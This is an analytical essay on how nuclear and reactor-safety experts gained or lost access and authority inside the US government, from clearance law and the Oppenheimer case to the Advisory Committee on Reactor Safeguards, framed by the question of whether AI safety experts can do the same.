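# How experts on catastrophic technological risk gained authority inside governments, and whether AI safety experts can

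## What it takes for experts to have authority inside a government

Since 1945 governments have brought in experts on nuclear weapons, reactor accidents, the spread of weapons to other countries and terrorism, and since 2023 several have begun to do the same with experts on artificial intelligence. Most of these experts work on catastrophic technological risk, the risk that a technology causes mass death or comparable harm through accident, misuse or loss of control. A few had enough authority to delay a reactor or a weapon that powerful people wanted, while many others, often with similar training, had no access to government. Why do governments listen to some experts on a danger, give them security clearances and follow their advice, while others can only write open letters?

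The word "influence" covers four things that a government can grant separately. *Access* is permission to see the information, systems or sites needed to judge the risk. *Voice* is a recognised right to be heard before officials decide. *Technical capacity* is the staff, laboratories and money that experts need to test claims themselves. *Power to stop* is legal or contractual authority to delay an action, set conditions on it or forbid it.

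An invented case shows how far apart these can lie. A ministry wants to open a depot for liquid chlorine on the edge of a city, and it employs a safety engineer. She has the plans and the keys to the site. Her laboratory tests forty of the depot's valves and finds that three crack in cold weather. She has a seat on the committee that advises the minister, and she uses it to present the result. The minister thanks her, remarks that the forecast is mild, and signs the opening order. The depot opens on schedule with the same valves. Nobody hid anything from her and nobody even disputed her figures, but the minister did not need her signature. (The reverse case is no better. An inspector whose signature the minister does need, but who has no laboratory, will mostly end up signing whatever the depot's operator puts in front of him.)

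Each community of experts below is assessed on its access, voice, technical capacity and power to stop. Access comes first here because in national security the state controls it through a formal procedure, and the details of that procedure explain a good deal about who becomes an insider.

### How an American security clearance works

A security clearance is a government's finding that a person may be trusted with classified information. The United States has three levels, confidential, secret and top secret, graded by how much damage a leak would do.

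Only a federal agency can start the process of getting someone a security clearance, and it does so for a post whose duties require access to secrets, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Security Clearance Process* (2023). A private contractor's employer must ask its client agency to start the process. Agencies may not request or approve eligibility beyond their actual requirements under *Executive Order 12968* (Federal Register, 1995). Candidates must normally be American citizens. An agency can make a limited exception for a foreigner with special expertise, tied to a specific project, if investigators can check the previous ten years of that person's life. Sponsorship is probably the hardest step for outside critics, since the agency whose work they doubt is often the one that decides whether it needs them.

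Once sponsored, the candidate fills in a long questionnaire, and investigators check the answers against records and interviews. The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA), part of the Defense Department, carries out about 95 per cent of federal background investigations. According to the Congressional Research Service, the fastest 90 per cent of cases in the 2019 fiscal year took an average of 125 days for a secret clearance and 172 for top secret, against goals of 74 and 114. Agencies can grant temporary access in the meantime, which matters if the government wants an expert in an emergency.

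An adjudicator in the sponsoring agency then decides. *Personnel Vetting 101 Applicant Toolkit* (Walsh, Beaghley and colleagues, 2026), a guide that RAND Corporation researchers wrote for the government, lists the thirteen published guidelines that adjudicators use. These include allegiance, foreign influence, money, alcohol, drugs, criminal conduct and outside activities. Few facts disqualify a person automatically, and adjudicators must weigh a person's whole history, including how long ago any trouble occurred. No guideline concerns how well candidates know their subject, so a clearance certifies that an expert can be trusted to keep secrets but is no evidence that the expert is right.

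A favourable clearance decision does not by itself give someone access to any particular file. The second condition is a need to know, which means that someone who already holds the information must determine that the newcomer needs that specific information for an authorised government task. This condition limits access more than clearance does, since about 4.2 million people held clearances in October 2019, nearly 1.4 million of them at top secret. Further restrictions apply to intelligence sources and certain sensitive programmes. The President, members of Congress and Supreme Court justices need no clearance, but the congressional staff who advise on technical matters do.

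Checks continue after a clearance is granted. Top secret holders used to face a new investigation at least every five years; the government is replacing that with continuous vetting, in which automated searches of records alert DCSA to possible problems. According to DCSA's *Investigations & Clearance Process*, holders must also report changes in their lives that might affect their eligibility. A person can also lose access without doing anything wrong. The 1995 order requires an agency to end access when the need for it ends, and Walsh and colleagues note that a clearance may go inactive when its holder moves to a job that doesn't involve secrets, although the holder remains eligible for a set period. So an official who resigns in protest over a secret programme normally loses access to the evidence for the protest.

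If an agency denies or revokes a person's clearance, the person can appeal, typically to the agency's own board or an administrative judge. Courts generally don't intervene.

### What the courts will not review

Courts stay out of clearance decisions mainly because of a case about a labourer, Thomas Egan, who worked at a naval yard in Bremerton, Washington, that refitted Trident nuclear submarines. In 1983 the Navy denied him a clearance, citing convictions for assault and for possessing a gun as a felon, two earlier gun convictions that he had not disclosed, and a past drinking problem. Every job at the yard was sensitive, so the Navy dismissed him. Egan appealed to the Merit Systems Protection Board, which hears federal employees' complaints about dismissal. The dispute reached the Supreme Court, which had to decide whether the board could review whether the Navy had been right to deny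 the clearance.

In *Department of the Navy v. Egan* (1988), the Court held by five votes to three that the board could not review the reasons for denying a clearance. The board could check only that the Navy had denied the clearance, that the job required one, that Egan had received the proper procedure and that no non-sensitive post was open to him. Justice Harry Blackmun wrote in the majority opinion that no one has a "right" to a clearance. An agency grants one only when doing so is "clearly consistent with the interests of the national security", so it should refuse in doubtful cases. The board asks whether the evidence on balance supports the employer, and Blackmun thought that applying this test to clearances would reverse the bias towards refusal. He added that an agency could refuse a clearance for reasons other than conduct, such as close relatives in a hostile country.

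The ruling is narrower than its reputation. Fisher (2009), in *Judicial Interpretations of Egan*, a study for the Law Library of Congress, noted that the case began as a question about what Congress had intended in a statute, and that officials and scholars later cited it to support broad, even unchecked, presidential power over secrets. He reviewed more than 180 judicial decisions, according to the Federation of American Scientists (2009), which has long campaigned against excessive secrecy. If Fisher is right, Congress could presumably pass a law giving a wider right of appeal. For now, though, an expert's access depends on an official judgement that no outside body is likely to re-examine. The physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer lost his clearance in 1954, long before *Egan*, and the ruling made it no easier for anyone in his position to get a remedy in court.

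### Nuclear secrets and the British system

American law treats a class of nuclear information called Restricted Data as secret from its creation, whoever produced it, until the government takes it out of the class. Most other information becomes secret only when an official decides that it needs protection and marks it, under rules that a president sets by executive order. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 created Restricted Data, which the act's 1954 successor defines as data on the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons, the production of special nuclear material (chiefly plutonium and enriched uranium), and the use of that material to produce energy. In principle, a physicist who works out a bomb design on her own, with no government money and no clearance, has produced Restricted Data.

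The Department of Energy and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission grant separate clearances for this material. The Q clearance, which requires roughly the same background investigation as a top secret clearance, covers the most sensitive Restricted Data, including weapon design. The L clearance is closer to an ordinary secret clearance and gives much narrower access. Holders of either clearance may see only the information they need for their work. Because nobody can lawfully build up and share a full knowledge of weapon design outside state control, the state decides who becomes an expert in it as well as which experts it listens to.

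In Britain, too, a department or approved contractor must sponsor a candidate for security clearance. United Kingdom Security Vetting carries out most of the checks. The Security Check supports regular access to secret material, and the more intrusive Developed Vetting supports regular access to top secret material. A civil servant who loses a clearance can appeal inside the department and then to an independent Security Vetting Appeals Panel, but the panel only makes recommendations.

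### Do governments find experts or make them?

Clearance rules cover only how an agency admits an expert it already wants. Political scientists and sociologists have given rather different explanations of why an agency wants an expert and why it picks one group over another.

The best-known answer in political science comes from Haas (1992), in *Introduction*, the opening article of a special issue of the journal *International Organization*. Peter Haas was writing about cooperation between states, on matters from nuclear arms control to whaling, and his term for the relevant experts was an epistemic community: a network of professionals with recognised expertise in some domain and an authoritative claim to knowledge that bears on policy there. Its members share four things:

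1. beliefs about values, which give them a reason to act;
2. beliefs about causes, which connect possible policies to outcomes;
3. tests of validity, meaning agreed criteria for what counts as knowledge in their field;
4. a common policy enterprise, a set of practices aimed at a set of problems in the conviction that people will be better off for it.

The chlorine engineer and her colleagues would qualify as an epistemic community if they all held that a preventable mass poisoning is intolerable, that cold cracks the valves, that a pressure test counts as evidence but an operator's assurance does not, and that no depot should open without inspection. Sharing a profession is not enough, because two chemists with identical degrees may agree on what counts as evidence but disagree on the other three points. The members don't have to be scientists either. Haas said this himself, and Cross (2013)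 repeated it in *Rethinking Epistemic Communities Twenty Years Later* because many of Haas's readers had assumed otherwise.

Haas attributes the demand for such people to uncertainty. Leaders who do not understand a problem cannot tell where their own interests lie, so they need someone to explain how it works and what each choice would lead to. They may not notice their ignorance until a crisis. (A sudden, visible accident or attack that moves a risk up the political agenda is often called a focusing event.) Leaders then ask experts for advice and delegate to them, and if the experts establish themselves in the bureaucracy, their influence can outlast the crisis.

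Haas did not claim that this always happens. He noted that the special issue drew on two schools of thought about crises. In one, leaders defer to whoever offers credible technical advice, while in the other they defer only to advice that serves ends they already had. He also conceded that earlier studies of scientists' effect on American policy had found slight and passing influence at best, and that when experts split into factions, politics tends to decide the outcome. Yet by his figures, the number of scientific and technical staff in the federal government nearly doubled between 1954 and 1983, from 123,927 to 238,041, so technical capacity can evidently grow a great deal without experts gaining much power. How united a community has to be is also unsettled, since the arms controllers Adler (1992) studied for the same issue were a collection of factions with common rivals.

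James Sebenius, another contributor, raised a sharper objection. In a passage that the wiki Powerbase quotes in *Epistemic community*, he complained that the approach treats knowledge and power as separable when they are bound together. This makes it hard to explain why a government listens to one community of experts and not to an equally knowledgeable rival.

In *Rethinking the "crisis of expertise"*, Stampnitzky (2023) argues that expertise is the outcome of an alliance between people who produce knowledge, a particular definition of a problem, and an intervention that somebody can carry out, rather than something individuals possess. When the alliance ends, so does the expertise, even if the same people are still there and know everything they knew before. She therefore argues that the "crisis of expertise", a supposed general loss of faith in experts, is a misdiagnosis. Economists and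 security specialists have gained influence in recent decades, while one family of alliances has declined, those that treated problems as products of society and tried to reintegrate the people causing them.

Stampnitzky's clearest case is American crime policy. In the 1960s the Kennedy and Johnson administrations consulted criminologists, sociologists and social workers, who traced crime to social conditions and prescribed rehabilitation. Urban riots followed in the late 1960s, along with a sense that the programmes had not worked as promised. By the end of the 1970s these experts had been displaced by a different network, around commentators such as James Q. Wilson, who saw the habitual criminal as a type to identify and lock away. Some people moved from the first network to the second, including Daniel Patrick Moynihan, whose 1965 report had blamed social forces. He went on to advise President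 Nixon and came to see the causes as closer to innate. Stampnitzky finds a similar turnover in the study of political violence, where specialists in "terrorism" displaced specialists in insurgency.

She studies only two American cases, which she says she chose as exemplary rather than at random. Both come from social science, where redefining a problem is easier than it would be with a physical fault such as a cracked valve. She also deliberately takes no position on whether the experts were right. That is a reasonable rule for a sociologist, but whether experts are right matters a great deal when the subject is mass death.

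The two views predict different things. If Haas is right, a serious accident should send leaders to the experts who were already warning about it, agreement among those experts should give them more influence, and permanent posts should protect them once the alarm fades. If Stampnitzky is right, the same accident may bring in different people, because it changes what officials think the problem is, as the riots did for crime. Agreement would then help experts less than offering something the state already wants to do. Posts would protect them only while officials define the problem the same way, and whole fields should appear after the money and the clearances do. The last prediction can be tested by checking whether a recognisable community existed before the government came looking for it.

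## The atomic scientists gain and lose access, 1945 to 1954

The American atomic scientists only partly pass that test. Physics was an established profession before any government wanted an atomic bomb, and in 1939 the physicist Leo Szilard approached the government himself, getting Albert Einstein to sign a letter warning President Roosevelt that Germany might build one. But people learned how to make atomic bombs only because the Manhattan Project, the army's wartime programme, hired them, gave them security clearances and put them to work in secret laboratories. By 1945 thousands of them had some access, but very few could make their views heard in government.

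### Two routes in the summer of 1945

When Germany surrendered in May 1945, many of the scientists lost their reason for building the bomb. At the project's Metallurgical Laboratory in Chicago, a committee of seven under the physicist James Franck asked the government not to use the bomb on Japan without warning (Franck, Hughes and colleagues, 1945, *The Franck Report*). The committee proposed first demonstrating the weapon to representatives of the United Nations, in a desert or on a barren island. If Japan still fought on, the United States might use the bomb, provided that the United Nations and the American public approved.

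The Franck Report's argument was mostly a forecast. Secrecy would protect the United States for a few years at most, because foreign physicists already knew the basic facts and the Soviet Union surely had uranium. Other countries would need three or four years to overcome the American head start and eight to ten to draw level. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949, four years after Hiroshima. The report also argued that a larger stockpile would not make America safe, since a nuclear war would favour whoever struck first and American industry was crowded into a few cities. It concluded that early use was a mistake whether or not international control was possible. If control was possible, a surprise attack on Japan would destroy the trust it depended on. If not, an arms race would begin "not later than the morning after our first demonstration", so the United States should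 delay that demonstration and build up its lead. Franck and his colleagues acknowledged that the demonstration they proposed made sense only if control was possible, and they left the government to judge whether it was.

Franck took the report to Washington to give to Henry Stimson, the Secretary of War. According to the Nuclear Museum's online history of the project, one of Stimson's aides falsely told Franck that the secretary was out of town, and Franck left the report with an assistant. Arthur Compton, the physicist in charge of the Chicago work, attached a note complaining that the committee had ignored the lives the bomb would save. Compton also thought that unless the bomb was used in this war, the world would have no adequate warning of the next one. Nobody knows whether Stimson read the report or the note. Project officials inked out some sentences in every copy of the report. Eugene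 Rabinowitch, who drafted it, later remembered feeling "surrounded by a kind of soundproof wall", according to the museum.

Szilard, who had sat on Franck's committee, then tried to reach President Truman directly. Szilard (1945), in *A Petition to the President of the United States*, asked for less than the report had and did not mention a demonstration. He asked only that the United States not use atomic bombs unless it had published detailed surrender terms and Japan, knowing them, had refused to surrender, and that Truman then weigh the moral responsibilities himself. The version dated 17 July, the day after the first test explosion, has 70 signatories, ranging from research assistants to the future Nobel laureate Eugene Wigner.

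The petition had to go through the chain of command whose plans it questioned. Szilard gave it to Compton, Compton to Colonel Kenneth Nichols, and Nichols to General Leslie Groves, the head of the project. Groves disliked Szilard and thought petitions endangered secrecy. According to Atomic Archive's *Unexpected Opposition*, J. Robert Oppenheimer, the director of the weapons laboratory at Los Alamos, stopped the petition from circulating there, and Groves held it until 1 August. The army had issued the order to bomb a week earlier. Stimson's assistant filed the petition as secret, and the Nuclear Museum concludes that neither Stimson nor Truman saw it.

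Groves also held back a poll. In *Poll Results of the Chicago Scientists*, Daniels (1945) reported to Compton that 23 scientists, 15 per cent of those voting in a secret ballot, wanted to use the bomb in whatever way was militarily most effective. Another 46 per cent wanted a military demonstration in Japan, followed by a new chance to surrender before full use. Someone in the project nevertheless used these figures to claim that 87 per cent favoured military use. The total reaches 87 only if it includes the 26 per cent who had asked for a demonstration in the United States with Japanese observers present.

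Signing carried some risk. On 4 July 1945 Groves wrote to Winston Churchill's science adviser, who had once employed Szilard, to ask about a meeting the adviser had had with him (Groves 1945, *Groves Seeks Evidence against Szilard*). After the war someone drew up two lists that sorted the signers into "Important" and "Not Important" and noted when many of them had left the project. Gene Dannen, who transcribed Szilard's petition, infers that officials used the lists for retaliation. That is plausible, but he doesn't name anyone who was retaliated against.

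Four scientists had much more direct access to policymakers. In May Stimson had set up the Interim Committee, a mostly civilian group that, according to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*, was to recommend how to use the bomb and what American atomic policy should be after the war. The committee appointed Compton, Oppenheimer, Enrico Fermi and Ernest Lawrence to a Scientific Panel. The Nuclear Museum suggests that it did so partly to appease discontented scientists. The museum gives the Franck Report as an example of the discontent, but the report can't have prompted the appointment, because the Panel was already meeting with the committee on 31 May, eleven days before Franck's group finished.

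On 16 June, Compton, Lawrence and colleagues (1945) answered in the two-page *Recommendations on the Immediate Use of Nuclear Weapons*. They fairly described the views of colleagues who wanted a demonstration, but sided with the others, writing that "we see no acceptable alternative to direct military use". They ended by saying that they claimed no special competence in the political, social and military problems that the bomb raised.

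Officials read the Panel's memorandum within days, but its effect is harder to establish. The Panel supported using the bomb, but the Interim Committee had already recommended using it as soon as possible and without warning, and on 21 June it repeated that recommendation, according to the history published by OSTI, the Energy Department's scientific information office. The Panel's only new proposal was that the United States tell Britain, the Soviet Union, France and China about the bomb before using it, and invite suggestions for cooperation. The committee reduced this to a remark that Truman should make to the Soviet leaders at the Potsdam conference.

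The Scientific Panel kept its advisory role. After the bombings, the Interim Committee asked it to plan future research. In *Letter from the Scientific Panel of the Interim Committee*, Compton, Lawrence and colleagues (1945) used the occasion to warn Stimson that they could propose no effective military defence against atomic weapons and could not promise lasting American superiority. Franck had made much the same case in June.

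### The scientists' campaign and the Act of 1946

The next fight was over who would control atomic energy in peacetime. Two War Department lawyers, Kenneth Royall and William Marbury, drafted a bill, and the notes of the Interim Committee (1945) show that both attended the committee's meeting on 19 July. Congressman Andrew May and Senator Edwin Johnson introduced the bill in October. It proposed a part-time commission and a powerful administrator, allowed serving military officers to hold the top posts, and set long prison terms for security breaches. May's committee held only one day of hearings on it.

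Scientists at Chicago, Oak Ridge and Los Alamos objected to the bill's provisions for military control, its penalties and the rush to pass it. They were now free to say in public that they had built the bomb, and reporters and congressmen wanted to meet them. They formed local associations, sent members to Washington to lobby, and won a second day of hearings, at which Szilard testified against the bill. In November the associations joined to form the Federation of Atomic Scientists, which soon became the Federation of American Scientists. They had no official standing, but this time they prevailed over Oppenheimer, Fermi and Lawrence, three of the four members of the Scientific Panel, who had urged Congress to pass the bill.

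The scientists probably could not have beaten the War Department alone. Officials in the White House and the Budget Bureau also disliked the bill, because it gave the President too little control of the commission, and Truman withdrew his support. Senator Brien McMahon wanted a new special committee of his own to handle the subject, and in December he introduced a rival bill for civilian control. The scientists' protests delayed the first bill long enough for the other opponents to organise, and the scientists supplied McMahon with expert witnesses.

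Truman signed the Atomic Energy Act on 1 August 1946. The act created the Atomic Energy Commission, with five full-time civilian commissioners appointed by the President and confirmed by the Senate, and gave it the laboratories, factories and bombs. The act also created a General Advisory Committee of nine civilians, appointed by the President, to advise on scientific and technical matters and meet at least four times a year. Because the committee was in the statute, the commission could not abolish it, whereas it could have abolished the reactor safety committee it set up in 1947. A Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, made up of nine senators and nine representatives, had a right to be kept "fully and currently informed".

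The armed services had a right of appeal that the scientists' advisory committee lacked. If the services' Military Liaison Committee objected to what the commission was doing, it could take the matter to the service secretaries, who could take it to the President.

The scientists did less well on secrecy. After Canada exposed a Soviet spy ring early in 1946, Congress tightened the secrecy provisions of McMahon's bill. The final act allowed the death penalty for passing on Restricted Data with intent to injure the United States. It also required the Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI) to report on the "character, associations, and loyalty" of everyone the commission employed.

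### The advice against the hydrogen bomb

Oppenheimer became the General Advisory Committee's first chairman. Its members included Fermi, the physicist Isidor Rabi and James Conant, the president of Harvard, which gave it unusual technical authority in addition to its legal position. After the Soviet test of August 1949, the commission asked the committee whether the United States should begin an all-out effort to build the "Super", a bomb powered by hydrogen fusion.

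The General Advisory Committee had excellent access within the government. The committee (1949) says that before giving its answer, it met the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the State Department's counsellor, the commission's intelligence staff and the head of the office that evaluated weapons.

Its report of 30 October first asked for more work on battlefield atomic weapons and a new source of neutrons, and for studies of how to produce more bomb material. It then described the Super, in which an ordinary fission bomb would ignite deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen, probably with the help of tritium, a rarer form. Only a full test could show whether a design worked, but the committee thought a determined effort had a better than even chance of producing a weapon within five years. Once ignition worked, the builders could make the explosion as large as they liked by adding deuterium,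 which was cheap.

None of the eight members present supported an all-out programme. (The ninth, the chemist Glenn Seaborg, who had also signed the Franck Report, was in Europe.) They disagreed about what to promise:

- Six members, Oppenheimer and Conant among them, wanted an unconditional commitment. They wrote that a super bomb "might become a weapon of genocide" and should never be produced. The existing stock of atomic bombs would serve well enough for retaliation, and an American programme would not deter a Soviet one.
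- Fermi and Rabi called the weapon "necessarily an evil thing considered in any light", but made the American commitment depend on the Soviet response. The President should invite other nations to join a pledge. Even without inspectors, they argued, the United States could probably detect a foreign test and would know that someone had broken it.

This went well beyond the scientific and technical advice that the act called for. In 1945 Oppenheimer and Fermi had said they had no special competence in political and military questions. Now they were telling a president what was wrong, in Fermi and Rabi's words, "on fundamental ethical principles". The change is defensible, since they could hardly describe a weapon with no upper limit on its power without discussing its purpose. But it also made their advice easier to set aside, because a general or a senator could claim to judge ethics and Soviet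 intentions as well as a physicist could.

The commissioners of the Atomic Energy Commission split three to two over whether to develop the hydrogen bomb, and explained their views to Truman in a November memorandum, *Development of a “Super” Bomb* (1949). David Lilienthal, the chairman, Sumner Pike and Henry Smyth advised against development. Smyth argued partly that a decision to wait was easier to reverse than a decision to go full speed. Gordon Dean and Lewis Strauss wanted to approach Moscow secretly about arms control and, if that failed, to build the bomb. Dean thought that renouncing it publicly would gain nothing and hand the Soviet Union a possible monopoly. The committee's case was weakest on this point. Its majority had thought it far from certain that the Soviet Union could build such a bomb within ten years, but the Soviet Union tested one in 1955, six years later.

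The Atomic Energy Commission also told Truman that it normally decided such questions itself, after consulting the Defense Department, but that this one was too large. It had a practical reason to refer the question to him as well, because McMahon was planning an early meeting of the Joint Committee, and some of its members had just returned enthusiastic from Berkeley and Los Alamos. The commissioners remarked that several scientists had become "missionaries" for the project. The act had given Congress its own way to hear experts, and congressmen who wanted the bomb could find distinguished physicists who agreed. *Atomic Shield*, the commission's official history by Hewlett and Duncan, describes a "military-Congressional alliance" that formed that winter.

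Truman gave the question to Lilienthal, Secretary of State Dean Acheson and Secretary of Defense Louis Johnson, a group that Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Blueprint for Cold War Defense* describes as a special committee of the National Security Council. They reported to him on 31 January 1950 in a meeting that lasted about seven minutes. Lilienthal explained his doubts, and Truman announced the same day that work on the hydrogen bomb would continue. The scientists had seen the secret evidence and put their case to the President in writing, with a majority of the commission behind them, but the government could proceed without their consent. The United States tested its first true hydrogen device in November 1952.

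### The Oppenheimer case

Oppenheimer left the committee in 1952 but remained a consultant under a contract that ran to 30 June 1954. By November 1953 Strauss, who had been on the losing side of the commission's 1949 vote, was its chairman. That month William Borden, a former director of the Joint Committee's staff, wrote to the FBI that Oppenheimer was probably a Soviet agent. President Eisenhower ordered officials to cut off Oppenheimer's access to secrets pending an investigation.

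Kenneth Nichols, the commission's general manager, sent Oppenheimer the formal charges in a letter of 23 December. As an officer in 1945, Nichols had forwarded Szilard's petition to his superiors. Of the letter's 24 allegations, 23 concerned Communist and left-wing connections, mostly before and during the war, and what Oppenheimer had told investigators about them. The last concerned his opposition to the hydrogen bomb. Nichols asked whether employing him was "clearly consistent with the interests of the national security" (quoted in Oppenheimer, 1954, *Oppenheimer Replies*), a standard the Supreme Court later cited in *Egan*. Oppenheimer answered that he had no wish to keep a post if nobody needed his advice, but could not accept that he was unfit to serve.

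The most serious of the older matters dated from the war, when a friend, Haakon Chevalier, told Oppenheimer of a way to pass information to the Soviet Union. Oppenheimer refused, but he waited months to report the approach and then invented parts of the story to protect Chevalier. The commission, which already included Strauss, knew about this in 1947 when it reviewed Oppenheimer's file and left his clearance in place.

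A personnel security board of three men heard Oppenheimer's case over about four weeks in April and May 1954. The hearing was meant to be an inquiry, but it ran like a trial in which one side held most of the documents. The board read the FBI's file beforehand with the Atomic Energy Commission's lawyer, Roger Robb. Oppenheimer's lawyer had no clearance, so he could not see the secret papers and had to leave the room when witnesses discussed them. The FBI was also eavesdropping on Oppenheimer's conversations with his lawyers.

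Robb questioned Oppenheimer at length about the committee's 1949 advice. In the exchanges printed in Time's *The Oppenheimer Case*, Oppenheimer said that the committee's opposition had not been permanent or unqualified. Robb read out the sentence saying that a super bomb should never be produced, and Oppenheimer conceded that the committee had opposed the whole programme, not just a crash effort.

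The board voted two to one against restoring Oppenheimer's clearance. The majority, Gordon Gray and Thomas Morgan, found him loyal and unusually discreet with secrets, but gave four reasons for refusing: disregard for security rules, susceptibility to influence, "disturbing" conduct over the hydrogen bomb, and a lack of candour in his testimony. Ward Evans, the only scientist on the board, dissented, pointing out that the commission had cleared Oppenheimer in 1947 on mostly the same facts.

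On 29 June, with one day left on Oppenheimer's contract, the commission upheld the result by four votes to one. In the main opinion, Strauss and two others based the decision on "fundamental defects" of character, which they illustrated with six episodes of false or evasive statements, and on associations with Communists that had gone beyond what was prudent. They said that he was entitled to his views on the hydrogen bomb and that they had attached no importance to them. A fourth commissioner, Thomas Murray, called him disloyal. Smyth, who had voted with Lilienthal in 1949, dissented.

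In December 2022, 55 years after Oppenheimer's death, Secretary of Energy Jennifer Granholm vacated the 1954 decision. Granholm (2022), in *Secretary Granholm Statement on DOE Order Vacating 1954 Atomic Energy Commission Decision*, called it the product of "a flawed process that violated the Commission's own regulations". In the order, she added that the commission's leaders seemed to have been less worried about secrets than eager to discredit Oppenheimer in debates over nuclear weapons. She did not rehear the evidence on his conduct or decide whether he should have had a clearance.

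The timing suggests that the commission used Oppenheimer's clearance to punish him for his advice. Little had changed in his file since 1947 except his record of opposing the hydrogen bomb, and a government that no longer wanted his opinion could have stopped asking for it. Rabi told the board as much in *In the Matter of J. Robert Oppenheimer*, the transcript edited by Polenberg (2002): "if you don't want to consult the guy, you don't consult him period". The commissioners' denial is also less convincing than it looks, because one of the six episodes they cited concerned his advice in 1949. Oppenheimer had testified that the committee was surprisingly unanimous, although he had received a letter from Seaborg beforehand that leaned towards building the bomb.

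Evidence also supports the other reading, that the commission judged character and associations. Oppenheimer admitted that he had lied to wartime security officers about an approach on behalf of Soviet intelligence. Congress had told the commission to consider character and associations as well as loyalty. The commission also did not purge everyone who had given the same advice as Oppenheimer. Rabi, who had called the hydrogen bomb evil, was chairman of the General Advisory Committee in 1954 and kept that post.

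The record best fits a combination of these readings. Oppenheimer's past made it possible to remove him, and his advice gave powerful people a reason to try. The rule settled every doubt against the individual, so they did not have to show that he had leaked anything or that his advice was wrong. The act protected the committee's existence, but its members had no comparable protection for their clearances.

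## Reactor safety experts: from advisory committee to regulator, 1947 to 2026

In June 1947 the Atomic Energy Commission set up the Reactor Safeguard Committee, a group of part-time consultants under the physicist Edward Teller. Ten years later Congress gave the committee's successor, the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards (ACRS), a legal duty to review every power reactor that came up for a licence, in public reports. Oppenheimer's committee never had such a duty.

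### Imagining the worst accident

Engineers had made cars and aeroplanes safer by studying crashes. Nobody wanted to learn about reactors that way, because an accident might contaminate a whole city. Teller's committee asked designers to imagine the worst accident their reactor could have and to show that its safety equipment would prevent it. The members then tried to think of a worse one, and judged the analysis inadequate if they could. *Controlling the Atom* (Mazuzan and Walker, 1984), a history written for the regulator, reports that the committee's first engineer thought safeguards should rest on experience rather than theory, and that he left after one meeting.

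Teller's friends called it the Committee for Reactor Prevention. The commissioners valued its frankness, but they regarded weighing safety against the rest of their programme as their own decision and did not ask for its advice on that. In 1953 they merged it with a committee on reactor sites to form the ACRS.

The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 opened nuclear power to private companies and made the commission responsible for both encouraging the new industry and licensing it. Members of Congress had considered dividing these jobs between two agencies, but trained people were scarce. Willard Libby, a commissioner, worried in 1955 that the benefits of atomic power would be "killed aborning by unnecessary regulation". The commission's first full-time reactor safety reviewers, an engineer and a physicist with two secretaries, soon joined a division that also helped companies enter the industry. In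 1956 the ACRS chairman, Rogers McCullough, took leave from the chemical company Monsanto to become a deputy director of that division. He remained ACRS chairman, which bothered some of the committee's members.

### The Fermi reactor

In January 1956 a group of companies led by Walker Cisler of Detroit Edison applied to build a reactor at Lagoona Beach, Michigan, about 30 miles from Detroit. They named it after Enrico Fermi. It was a fast breeder, a type of reactor that is cooled by liquid sodium and makes more fuel than it uses by turning uranium into plutonium. The core of EBR-I, the commission's small experimental breeder in Idaho, had partly melted in November 1955.

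Mazuzan and Walker describe three main doubts within the ACRS. First, the committee wanted a clear demonstration that heating the core would not speed up the chain reaction in the new design. Heating slows the reaction in a stable reactor, but it had sometimes sped it up in EBR-I, possibly because the fuel rods bowed. Second, the committee feared that melted fuel could collect at the bottom of the reactor, start a runaway reaction and burst the containment, the sealed structure around the reactor. A physicist working for the company had calculated that a different accident would release as much energy as five tons of TNT, but he had not finished the calculation for this one. Third, nobody had built a prototype, and the commission's next experimental breeder, EBR-II, existed only as a design.

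McCullough put these doubts in a letter of 6 June 1956, writing that there was "insufficient information available at this time" to give assurance that the reactor could run at that site without danger to the public. All the members approved the letter, though they disagreed about how likely further experiments were to settle the matter. Harvey Brooks, who led the subcommittee on fast reactors, was among the optimists. But he wrote afterwards that new technologies produce surprises, often in details that look trivial, and that only a prototype would expose them. He thought the committee should take the most cautious view and let the commissioners decide how much risk to accept.

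The commissioners treated the letter as an internal paper. On 28 June their chairman, Lewis Strauss, defended the slow progress of private reactors before a House subcommittee and mentioned that he would attend the ground-breaking on 8 August, although the commission had not yet decided whether to grant the permit. The next day Commissioner Thomas Murray read the advisory committee's conclusions to the same subcommittee to support a request for research money. He then told Senator Clinton Anderson, chairman of the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, about them. When Anderson demanded the letter, the commission sent it but asked him to keep it confidential, and he returned it. The commission also refused to give Michigan's governor a copy.

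The commission had a better case for secrecy than this suggests. Harold Price, who ran the licensing staff, argued that releasing a single letter would mislead outsiders, because his staff and the committee normally argued until both were satisfied. His staff accepted most of the committee's technical points about the Fermi reactor but expected to have answers before it started up, and the company had promised to run many of the tests.

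On 1 August the commissioners voted three to one for a conditional construction permit. Murray voted against it after McCullough told him that the committee's views had not changed. Another commissioner, Harold Vance, admitted that the commission would not ordinarily grant a permit before it was satisfied about safety, but he thought waiting might delay an important programme. The commission's press release did not mention the split vote.

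Labour unions challenged the permit, but the Supreme Court upheld it in 1961. In October 1966, while the reactor was running, a loose piece of zirconium lining blocked the flow of sodium and some of the fuel melted. The containment held and nobody was hurt. Brooks had been right about the danger of trivial details, although the explosion the committee had feared did not happen.

### Why a published letter had force

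Anderson wanted to stop the commission from hiding such a letter again. His staff studied its licensing procedures, and in March 1957 he introduced a bill to make the ACRS a statutory committee that would review every application for a power or test reactor. The bill would also require publication of the committee's reports and a public hearing on each application. The commission had opposed compulsory hearings and routine publication, but it badly wanted the Price-Anderson Act, under which the government would cover accident damage beyond what private insurers would pay for. Reactor companies had said they needed that cover. Congress passed the two bills together, and according to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *ACRS History*, the resulting act required the hearings and publication of the committee's reports.

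The ACRS still had no power to stop a reactor, but ignoring it had become riskier. If the commission licensed a reactor that the committee opposed, opponents could quote the committee's letter at the hearing, in court and in the local newspaper. Vance had anticipated this in 1956, when he told his colleagues that the average layman considered the committee's opinion more important than the science behind it. An applicant therefore had good reason to change the design before the committee wrote its letter.

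A case from 1964 suggests that experts could stop a reactor by publishing their doubts. Pacific Gas and Electric wanted to build one at Bodega Bay, California, near the San Andreas fault. The ACRS thought an acceptable design was possible, but the commission's staff published a report calling the site unsuitable. The company gave up within days, before the commissioners had ruled.

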